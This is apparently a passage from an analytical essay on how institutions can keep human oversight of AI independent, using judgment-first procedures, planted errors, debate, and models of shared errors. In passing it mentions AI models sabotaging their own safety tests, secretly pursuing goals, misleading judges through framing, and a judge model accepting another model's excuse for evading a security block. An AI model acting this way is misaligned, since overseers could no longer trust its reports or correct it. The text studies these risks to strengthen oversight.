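An engineer on Boeing's payroll can slant the documents she handles. A former employee who joins the agency can bring the company's assumptions along, though colleagues may argue with them. A supplier, however, can change an AI tool for every analyst at once, and the analysts may not know it has changed.

This has happened to ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The next month, an unauthorised change at xAI made its chatbot Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. People noticed both changes because the answers were so odd. If an update made a model slightly more likely to describe incidents as "configuration errors", an agency might not notice for months.

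Hiring more analysts doesn't remove a bias they all share. If a hundred analysts rate companies' safety on a five-point scale, and each is typically off by half a point, some too kind and some too harsh, their average will be off by only about 0.05 points. If they all adopt ratings from a model that favours its maker by 0.2 points, roughly what Finke and Casper found for Anthropic's models, the average will be off by the full 0.2.

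The supplier may also be able to see what the agency asks the model. If a company knew which of its incidents an investigator had asked a model to summarise, it would know where to focus its legal defence. Contracts can forbid suppliers from monitoring queries, and an agency can run the model on its own servers and refuse updates until it has tested them. These measures protect the agency against snooping and sudden changes, but not against a bias the model acquired in training. Publicly owned tools, which the next section considers, are a more ambitious remedy.

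### The cost of refusing

An agency could avoid all this by not using the companies' models, but it might then depend on the companies more. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. At one a minute, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them. An agency with the same transcripts and no AI could read a small sample or accept Anthropic's account of them. If it accepted Anthropic's account, it would still be relying on Claude's reading, but would have had no say in Claude's instructions.

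Using a competitor's model would solve only part of the problem, as it does for a single evaluator. The competitor might also profit from a harsh verdict on the company being checked.

Whichever models it used, the agency would need staff who could check the models' work, and the Boeing case gives some idea of how many. The FAA's own flight-test staff already knew that MCAS had changed, so the FAA didn't have to hire 10,000 people to find out. It needed a rule that sent any such change back to the certification engineers, and enough engineers with time to ask what the change meant. An AI agency could use company models for the bulk reading and still require developers to report changes to a model or its safeguards directly to the agency's specialists, who would decide what to examine again.

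## Ways to keep some human judgment unassisted

An agency that uses AI models for its bulk reading relies on its specialists to notice the models' mistakes. They can do this only if they sometimes form a view that the models haven't shaped. Some proposals protect causal independence by withholding the AI's verdict until the overseer has reached her own. Others protect institutional independence by changing who supplies her tools and advice. None can guarantee statistical independence, because an unassisted person may still make the same mistake as the AI, but some help institutions measure how statistically independent the two are.

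### Recording a verdict first

In the simplest procedure, the evaluator writes down her verdict before she sees the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and point out that it also leaves a record for later audits.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, as evidence for this procedure. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people without AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation did so only 8% of the time. The figure was 27% under three other designs, which made people decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

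This is weaker support than it seems, because only one of the three designs required people to make a judgment before seeing the advice, and the 27% combines all three. That figure is also well below the 49% that people achieved alone. Across all the questions, people were no more accurate with these designs than with immediate advice, presumably because the designs also led them to reject some good advice.

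In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge better before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Both groups then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. At this stage only 43% of the first group were right, compared with 34% of the second, and the difference could be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged correctly before seeing the AI's assessment then abandoned their answer.

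Specialists may hold on to their views more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first later changed only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. On findings with the most reliable answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, 94% against 96%. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had recorded their own assessments still moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, whether or not this made them more accurate.

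Judging first can also make some decisions worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher. Those who judged first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be chance.

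Another problem in the trial was that doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the chatbot, and these seem to have influenced its analysis. The chatbot was told to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An institution can avoid this by getting the AI's answer in a separate session.

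An institution that only wants the most accurate answer, and whose AI is better than its staff, may do well to let the AI go first. Having staff judge first is more useful to an institution that wants a check on the AI, provided it keeps their first verdict and acts on it. If an evaluator thinks a model is unsafe but changes her mind after reading the AI's view, someone else should have to answer her original concern in writing, even though this will cause some unnecessary delays.

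The procedure fails if an AI has already chosen the evidence, so the evaluator has to read some originals selected by a person or at random. She also needs to be able to answer "I can't tell". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it.

### Planting errors

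Institutions can check whether the verdicts reviewers record first are any good by planting known errors in the material under review. Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects that caused no visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them.

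*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses planted errors to measure a reviewer's independence from the AI. The measure is the share of the AI's own errors that she misses, divided by the share of separately planted errors that she misses. If she misses 50% of the AI's errors but only 20% of those a colleague planted, the ratio is 2.5, which suggests she shares the AI's blind spots. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. The measure works only if the two sets of errors are about equally hard to spot and the institution knows what errors the AI made.

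Sufficiently subtle errors are hard to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into psychology papers to test AI reviewers, which caught the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making the errors subtler often required deleting information from a paper. Someone planting sabotage in a transcript might similarly delete the step in which an agent asked for permission. If an AI writes the errors, they will probably be the kinds that AI already comes up with.

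Tests with few planted errors also give imprecise results. A reviewer who catches six of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like, so institutions have to keep replacing the errors. Somebody must also remove the errors before they reach a real report. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for AI monitors and the people who review AI work, and says that no results for human reviewers are public.

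*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator. All the indicators are useful, but each can mislead:

| Condition | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors caught without AI | Real errors may be harder |
| Enough time | Usual review time compared with the time available | A page can be open while nobody reads it |
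| Information | Gaps in the records behind decisions | Reviewers may not read a complete record |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of decisions with a first verdict on file, and how often reviewers disagree with the AI | The first verdict may be a guess |
| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time, and overrides compared with the AI's error rate | Reviewers may override the wrong cases |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest | Separate organisations can share errors |
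| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in drills | Stopping a real release takes more courage |

Some of these indicators can reveal a failure even when the correct answer isn't known for every case. If an AI tool is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 1%, she catches at most a tenth of its errors.

### Keeping people able to judge alone

A person's unassisted judgment is worth little if they can't do the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. An evaluator might spend one day a month reading transcripts unaided. She would need cases with known answers, such as transcripts with planted errors, so that somebody could tell her what she missed. The same cases could also be used to measure her skill.

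New staff could train without AI before they get access to it, since the evidence that AI harms skills is strongest for learners. An institute could give a new evaluator access to AI summaries once she catches a set percentage of planted errors on her own. But the institute would have to pay her for months of slow work, and nobody has established how much training or practice is enough.

A practice rule can easily become a formality if nobody checks it, as with the FAA's advice to airlines on hand-flying. An institute should therefore count practice days and track how well people do on them. The practice material will also need updating as models change.

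Mitchell and colleagues also propose measures against fatigue and conflicts of interest, including compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and barring people from giving approvals that benefit them. Employers would drop targets for the number of reviews completed. They could also watch for signs of inattention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. But this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a page open for longer.

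In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that organisations must give overseers time, training, authority and expertise in the subject. Otherwise overseers risk becoming "liability sponges", blamed for failures they had no means to prevent. Without these conditions, a judgment-first form would mostly add to the evaluator's paperwork.

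### Panels, suppliers and technical staff

A standing panel that works without AI would protect causal independence for a whole institution. Its members would read the original material, record their verdicts separately, and only then discuss them. The institution would compare their conclusions with those of its AI-assisted teams. The panel would be useful even if it were usually less accurate than the teams, because researchers need an unassisted baseline to tell whether AI is making the teams worse at oversight.

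There is little direct evidence about such panels. A panel would read too slowly to get through many test runs of 13 million tokens, so it would have to work on samples or narrow questions. It could also lose its independence if it relied on reports that other people had written with AI. Members who avoided AI for years might become poor judges of what it can do, so they should probably serve for a limited time and then return to ordinary work.

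Changing the supplier of AI tools mainly protects institutional independence. A regulator could use a competitor's model, or a publicly owned one that no AI company can alter or withdraw. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released such a model, Apertus, in 2025, and opened its training data to inspection. But public models are likely to be weaker than the best commercial ones, and a government may have its own interest in the regulator's verdict. Since models from different suppliers often share errors, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again how much their errors overlap whenever a model changes.

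Disclosing how AI was used helps others decide how much weight to give a judgment, though it doesn't make the judgment more independent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, how far AI assisted the review, and when any defects were found. Companies could then check whether assisted reviewers miss more defects. For a committee, a record of what each member had concluded before consulting AI would be more useful than a vague note that "AI was used."

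Legislatures could hire more technical staff of their own. The US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body that opened in 1974 and studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Congress closed it in 1995. Moran wants it back because it gave lawmakers a source of information besides the industry. Six of the largest technology companies together now employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

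The office cost only about $20 million a year, so money is not a strong objection. But its reports often took more than a year, which would be too slow for many questions about AI. Congress can also get technology assessments from the Government Accountability Office, which has had a dedicated team for them since 2019. Moran, an advocate, calls the old office a resounding success, but we can't tell from its record how well a new one would handle AI. A revived office would make Congress less dependent on companies for expertise, but its analysts might still draft their reports with those companies' chatbots, so it would need its own judgment-first rules.

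### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
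- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

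None of this requires an unassisted judgment. A hiring tool could show a recruiter its verdict before she has read the application and still help her "remain aware" of automation bias by displaying a warning. Awareness may not be enough, since warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its effect on their views. Mitchell and colleagues complain more generally that rules of this kind give little indication of whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision.

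Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring independent judgments in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may still know what the system concluded when they make their checks.

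Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even then, the article won't cover every overseer. Summarising a new model's test transcripts isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't normally cover the evaluator's chatbot.

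### Why bans are hard to enforce

Rules that require unassisted judgment are hard to enforce. More than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers who were barred from using AI admitted using it anyway, and detectors can mistake polished human writing for a chatbot's. People may also break a ban by accident, because search engines now show AI summaries by default and writing software offers unrequested suggestions. An official who looks up a law may read an AI's interpretation before the law itself.

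An institution can tell an evaluator not to use AI, but it then has to rely on her honesty or search for traces of AI use. Alternatively, it can design the work so that her first judgment is observable. For example, its software could give her the original transcripts, record her verdict and reasons with the time, and only then show her the AI's analysis. She could use AI freely afterwards, so she would have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban.

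This design can't show that her recorded verdict came from unassisted judgment. She might ask a chatbot on her phone, or type "probably safe" to get to the next screen. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to judge first didn't follow the procedure every time, even though a researcher ran the session. Rewarding accurate first verdicts would discourage lazy guesses but give people a stronger reason to consult AI secretly.

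An institution can look for signs that reviewers are breaking a ban on consulting AI without proving what any individual did. It could occasionally have them work in a supervised room with no internet connection. Suppose they catch 60% of an AI tool's errors in that room but only 30% in the first verdicts they record at their desks. They may be consulting AI at their desks, or they may be hurrying. In either case, the institution has learned that their first verdicts are not protecting it as intended, which the ban alone would not have shown.

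Making people think first can also make other safeguards less effective. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), people who saw no warnings followed a manipulative AI's recommendations 72% of the time. Timely warnings cut this to 54%. With warnings plus an extra step meant to make people think, the rate was 63%, not significantly different from the rate without warnings. Institutions should test a judgment-first form before requiring everyone to use it.

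### Which decisions deserve the cost

Human attention is too scarce for people to review everything without AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests five criteria for deciding how much to leave to machines: how bad a mistake would be, whether people can undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent test exists, and whether an adversary could shape the evidence. It recommends that people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse and there is time for proper review.

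By these criteria, deciding whether to release a powerful model's weights publicly is a strong candidate for unassisted human judgment, since the developer can't take them back. Deciding whether a model sabotaged its own safety tests is another, because the model may have influenced the evidence. Sorting transcripts by topic is a poor candidate. Checking a formal mathematical proof is too, because a proof checker does that better than a person could. When a system must respond to an attack within seconds, people should set its limits beforehand and review its actions later.

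The institution also needs evidence that unassisted reviewers catch errors the assisted ones miss. Suppose assisted reviewers wrongly clear two dangerous models in every 100 release decisions, and adding an unassisted review to each decision would catch one of them. If each extra review took one person two weeks, stopping that one release would take about four years of one person's work, plus the delays from false alarms. That would be worthwhile if the release could cause a catastrophe, but far too much work if the likely harm were a few rude chatbot replies. If unassisted reviewers caught neither model, the effort would be better spent on training them or on a different kind of test.

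Institutions should choose which decisions to reserve for unassisted human judgment well before a deadline, because as one approaches they can easily persuade themselves that a case is routine. People should also review, without AI, a few randomly chosen cases that seem unimportant, especially if an AI helped decide which cases were unimportant.

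## Whether independence matters more than stronger AI-assisted oversight

An unassisted review takes two weeks, and the same person could check many more cases in that time with AI's help. Some argue that people can no longer oversee advanced AI without such help, while others argue that it keeps reviewers from seeing the errors that matter most. Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different errors.

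### What people can no longer check alone

An overseer can have too much to read, or she can have something too hard to judge. The first problem has already arrived. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also studied more than 2,000 public code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' output rose by a median of 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, so a manager who only counted reviews would have noticed nothing. (Fewer comments might also mean cleaner code, but probably not that much cleaner.)

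Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company expects review to become the bottleneck once people only review code, if they can't keep up with Claude. It also tested Claude as a reviewer and found that, if Claude had reviewed every change to the codebase, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs.

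An overseer who refuses AI help keeps her independence, but she may not understand the system well enough for her judgment to be useful. Similarly, an inspector who can't read engineering drawings might certify a bridge without owing the builder anything or being influenced by anyone, but her approval wouldn't make the people who drive across it any safer.

### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well alone. Most researchers call it scalable oversight, but Jain and colleagues prefer the newer name because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking more outputs. The main proposals date from 2018.

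Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges who won. For example, one might say that a 400-page set of transcripts contains no sabotage, while the other says it does and points to a deleted file on page 212. The first replies that the file was temporary. They now disagree about a single file, which the judge can look up. Its proposers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that training AI systems to win debates also trains them to be honest.

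In amplification, proposed by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer those, and she combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to match what she and the copies achieved together, and she uses copies of that AI to tackle harder questions. Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, applies a similar idea to evaluation. People train AI helpers on tasks they can judge, then use those helpers to judge tasks they can't.

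All three proposals still rely on human judgment, but apply it to smaller questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the aim as oversight that stays reliable even when the overseer can't reproduce the reasoning she is assessing. The paper also warns that a debater can mislead a judge through framing, even when all its evidence is true.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which AI assistance helped people find more flaws in summaries. Other experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer it has been assigned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often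 went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Asking one chatbot for its view, as an evaluator might, is much closer to consultancy than to debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they were still wrong more than four times in ten. Weaker language models judging debates showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate. This matters because much current work uses a weaker AI as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, uses debate to produce the scores that train a model. It also cites a 2025 study of oversight in four games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

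In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts did no better than people without help, perhaps because they ignored both. A simpler arrangement worked better, with the AI deciding the sentences it was confident about and people deciding the rest. It was right on 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and on 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. The gain depended on people and the AI making different mistakes, so it also counts in favour of independence.

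Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used a protocol such as debate in production. As far as outsiders can tell, companies mostly use AI reviewers and monitors of the kind Anthropic describes. People who defend "AI-assisted oversight" may be thinking of debate rather than the chatbots and summaries that overseers actually use.

### Having AI do the safety research

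The case for AI assistance also applies to safety research. If AI speeds up work on making models more capable while people do safety research by hand, safety will fall behind. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says AI companies fear that humanity will otherwise be "left in the dust". Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves. Building that model would be much easier than aligning systems smarter than people, and it could then work on that harder problem.

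AI agents have already done well at some of this research. Anthropic gave a team of them an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods from agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. However, the researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could test and revise many times.

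Both tasks came with a score, but much of safety research doesn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a future model. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they test for something related, such as honesty in conversation, and someone has to judge how much they can infer from the results. It is hard to train an AI to make this judgment well if the people grading it can't make it well themselves.

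### The errors that survive

The best argument for independence is that oversight changes which errors remain. Developers fix the errors that reviewers notice, and training on human approval discourages models from repeating them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If the reviewers use AI, these will include the errors their AI shares with the system under review. The reviewers' reports will look better every year, partly because the system has improved and partly because reviewers can't detect the faults that remain.

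Shared errors also make evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each suggesting that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper doubles the odds that this is true, and the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten rest on the same false assumption about how models behave, they may provide almost no evidence. Every paper could pass careful review, and the combined assessment would still be badly wrong.

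In most sciences, somebody eventually finds such a mistake. Physicists in the 19th century, working without AI, believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments forced them to give up the idea. With a safety assessment, people may discover the mistake only after a dangerous model has been released.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing forms of amplified oversight can solve this. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one faulty step refutes it, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings whose errors are correlated. Irving, who helped invent debate, co-wrote the paper.

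Institutions may also be unable to return to unassisted review. An institute that relies on assisted review for five years and then suspects a shared error will need people who can judge the same material alone. It may have none left, and METR's trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI suggests that hiring them could be hard. Keeping a few such people in practice takes resources every year, but it gives the institute a record of unassisted verdicts that it couldn't create later.

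This is a strong argument against trusting assisted review alone, but a weaker one for unassisted review, because unassisted people would also miss many of the errors Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. They expect agents to make "alien" mistakes that no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check for that, while another AI easily could. Bowkis and colleagues mostly propose better training and better forms of amplified oversight.

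Bodkin and colleagues suggest a compromise that tests understanding instead of banning assistance. In their "comprehension audits", outside experts choose a piece of research at short notice, and the people responsible have to explain it without using AI to work out their answers. If they can't, the company would have to pause that work and any release that depends on it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. No leading AI company has tried this yet. The audits would catch an engineer who approved code she never read, but perhaps not one who believes a mistaken explanation she learned from an AI, especially if the auditor had prepared with the same AI.

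### How a better adviser can make people worse

Two mathematical models from 2026, by the same researchers at MIT and Northwestern University, help show when AI advice should improve a person's judgment. Both suppose that a person and an AI each hold some of the clues to a question. The important quantity is the overlap, λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the AI's advice than without it. The models are mainly about people who commit correlation neglect and count the shared clues twice. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the person chooses between two answers by adding up the evidence:

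total = her evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

If she trusts the AI fully (trust = 1), two thresholds follow. Let *r* be the strength of the AI's evidence divided by the strength of hers:

- the advice makes her less accurate if *r* < 2λ − 1;
- the AI alone is more accurate than the pair if *r* > (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ.

Between these thresholds, the pair is more accurate than either of them alone.

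Suppose she has 100 equally useful clues and is right 84.1% of the time on her own. Nine in ten of the AI's clues are ones she already has. The model then gives:

| Clues the AI has (shared with her) | AI alone | Her with the AI | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (9) | 62.4% | 83.5% | Her alone |
| 30 (27) | 70.8% | 83.1% | Her alone |
| 100 (90) | 84.1% | 84.8% | The pair |
| 110 (99) | 85.3% | 85.1% | AI alone |

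The AI with 30 clues is considerably better than the one with 10, yet she does worse with it. Only two of its extra 20 clues are new to her. She already has the other 18 and now counts them twice, so she gives too little weight to the clues that only she has. Once the AI has most of her clues, she counts nearly all of them twice, so their relative weights are roughly right again and the harm disappears. If she shares fewer than half of the AI's clues, its advice never makes her less accurate, however weak it is.

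The harm in this model is small, at most about 1.4 percentage points for someone who trusts the AI fully, though it can be larger for someone who trusts it more than that. But correlation neglect also makes her overconfident, which a count of right answers doesn't show. In the third row, she feels as sure as someone with 200 clues, although she and the AI have only 110 between them. In the earlier model, from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, she estimates a quantity and is penalised for how far off she is. If the overlap is high enough in that model, the pair never outperforms the better of the two working alone.

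More capable AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between what it knows and what people know. If a new model learns more clues from the same pool as the old one, the share of its clues that people already have stays about the same. Both papers therefore recommend training AI to supply what people miss. Trusting the AI less also protects people from double-counting, but it wastes more of a good adviser's knowledge.

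The later paper tested its model on data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help. They mainly erred by trusting the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap was also low, roughly 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller model. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the people it helped.

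GPT-4o's higher score wouldn't make it a good check on its own mistakes, though. Trained evaluators may also overlap with their tools much more than these volunteers did, since both draw on the same transcripts and research.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a body of work contains 1,000 errors. Of these, 100 are shared, meaning that the reviewers' AI tool would make or accept the same mistake, and the other 900 are ordinary. Assisted reviewers catch 90% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the shared ones. Unassisted reviewers catch 60% of each kind.

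| | Unassisted | Assisted | Unassisted, then assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors missed (of 900) | 360 | 90 | 36 |
| Shared errors missed (of 100) | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| All errors missed | 400 | 180 | 72 |

Assistance more than halves the number of missed errors, but it more than doubles the number of missed errors that are shared. If *s* is the proportion of all errors that are shared, assisted reviewers catch 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* of the total. Unassisted reviewers catch 60%, so they catch more only if over 37.5% of all errors are shared.

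The errors may not be equally harmful. If a shared error does *c* times as much damage as an ordinary one, assisted review lets through 90 + 90*c* units of harm and unassisted review 360 + 40*c*. Unassisted review therefore lets through less harm only if *c* is above 5.4. That threshold falls to 2.4 if shared errors make up 20% of the total and rises to about 29 if they make up 2%.

An institution can also do both. Its reviewers first record what they find without AI, then review the material again with AI, and the institution keeps every flag from either pass. If the misses are independent, the two passes together catch 96% of ordinary errors and 64% of shared ones. The misses probably aren't independent, but even in the worst case the institution catches 90% of ordinary errors and 60% of shared ones, because neither pass can remove the other's flags.

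Adding an unassisted pass creates more work and more false alarms. If each pass wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, together they could flag nearly 10%. An institution might be able to run the unassisted pass on only a tenth of its cases. If it chose those cases at random, the proportion of shared errors it caught would rise only from 10% to 15.4%.

Once the errors that assisted reviewers caught are removed, 180 remain, and half of those are shared, which is well above 37.5%. The next hour of review is therefore better spent on an unassisted check of work that has already passed, preferably by somebody who hasn't seen the AI's report. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that the better a process is at removing ordinary errors, the larger the proportion of shared errors among those it leaves.

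### What the answer depends on

Nobody knows what proportion of a frontier model's errors its evaluators' AI tools also make. Studies of correlated errors mostly use questions with known answers, but the errors that would matter most are the ones nobody has identified. An institution could get a rough idea by counting the errors that unassisted reviewers find in work that assisted reviewers have passed, though this would leave out the errors that both groups miss.

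How much harm a shared error does is also uncertain. An error isn't worse just because it is shared, and many shared errors will be trivial, such as a misread date. A shared error could be much worse if several institutions use the same tool, because they would all miss the problem at once and none could warn the others. It could also be worse if the models share a tolerance for misbehaviour, as when a judge model accepts another model's excuse for getting around a security block. A factor of 5.4 seems quite possible for these two kinds of error, but less so for shared errors in general.

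People disagree most about whether unassisted reviewers will keep catching 60% of errors. If tasks get so hard that they catch only 30%, while assisted reviewers do as well as before, unassisted reviewers would catch more only if over 75% of errors were shared. At that catch rate, if 10% of errors were shared, unassisted review would prevent more harm only if each shared error did more than 27 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If unassisted reviewers catch only 10%, they do no better than assisted reviewers on either shared or ordinary errors.

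But assisted reviewers may also miss more errors on harder tasks. Suppose they now catch 60% of ordinary errors and 10% of shared ones, while unassisted reviewers catch 40% of both. The thresholds hardly change, to 40% and a factor of six. So defenders of assistance need to show that assisted reviewers are declining less than unassisted ones, including on the errors their tools share, and not just that unassisted reviewers are getting worse.

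Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and approve as they happen. They also cite evidence that better reasoning in models can worsen the failures overseers need to catch. If they are right, AI assistance may be less reliable as people come to need it more.

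### Reasons that people can grasp

Even if assisted review were shown to catch more errors of every kind, some people would still object to it when reviewers couldn't follow the reasoning behind their own verdicts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that people can recognise authority as justified only if, among other things, it gives them reasons they can understand and evaluate. On this view, a government wrongs its people if it bans a model because an AI advised it to and can't explain why, even if the ban was wise.

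*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that we expect judges and elected officials to do more than apply principles correctly. We also expect the principles to mean something to them, and we hold them morally responsible for misapplying those principles. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) also says that people may value understanding for its own sake, but adds that understanding a decision doesn't make it legitimate.

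These arguments are stronger reasons for overseers to understand their decisions than for them to work without AI. An official meets her obligation to the public if she used a chatbot to learn how a safety test works and can now defend her decision in her own words, but not if she consulted nobody and relied on intuition. The arguments also apply better to some decisions than to others. Few people feel less free because a computer checked a mathematical proof, but citizens have a claim to decide for themselves how much risk their country should accept from a new technology.

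Critics doubt that a lack of understanding is wrong in itself. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opaque decisions are illegitimate only when the opacity leads to a violation of the public's rights or of the duties owed to it. If someone loses a licence and can't appeal because nobody can tell her the reason, her complaint is about being unable to appeal rather than the opacity itself. People also live under many rules they don't understand in detail, such as aircraft safety standards, and few feel wronged by this.

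Another reply appeals to the "service conception" of authority, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses. On this view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient may do well to follow a doctor whose reasoning she doesn't understand. By the same logic, citizens could accept an AI's decisions without understanding them, provided its decisions were reliably better than their own.

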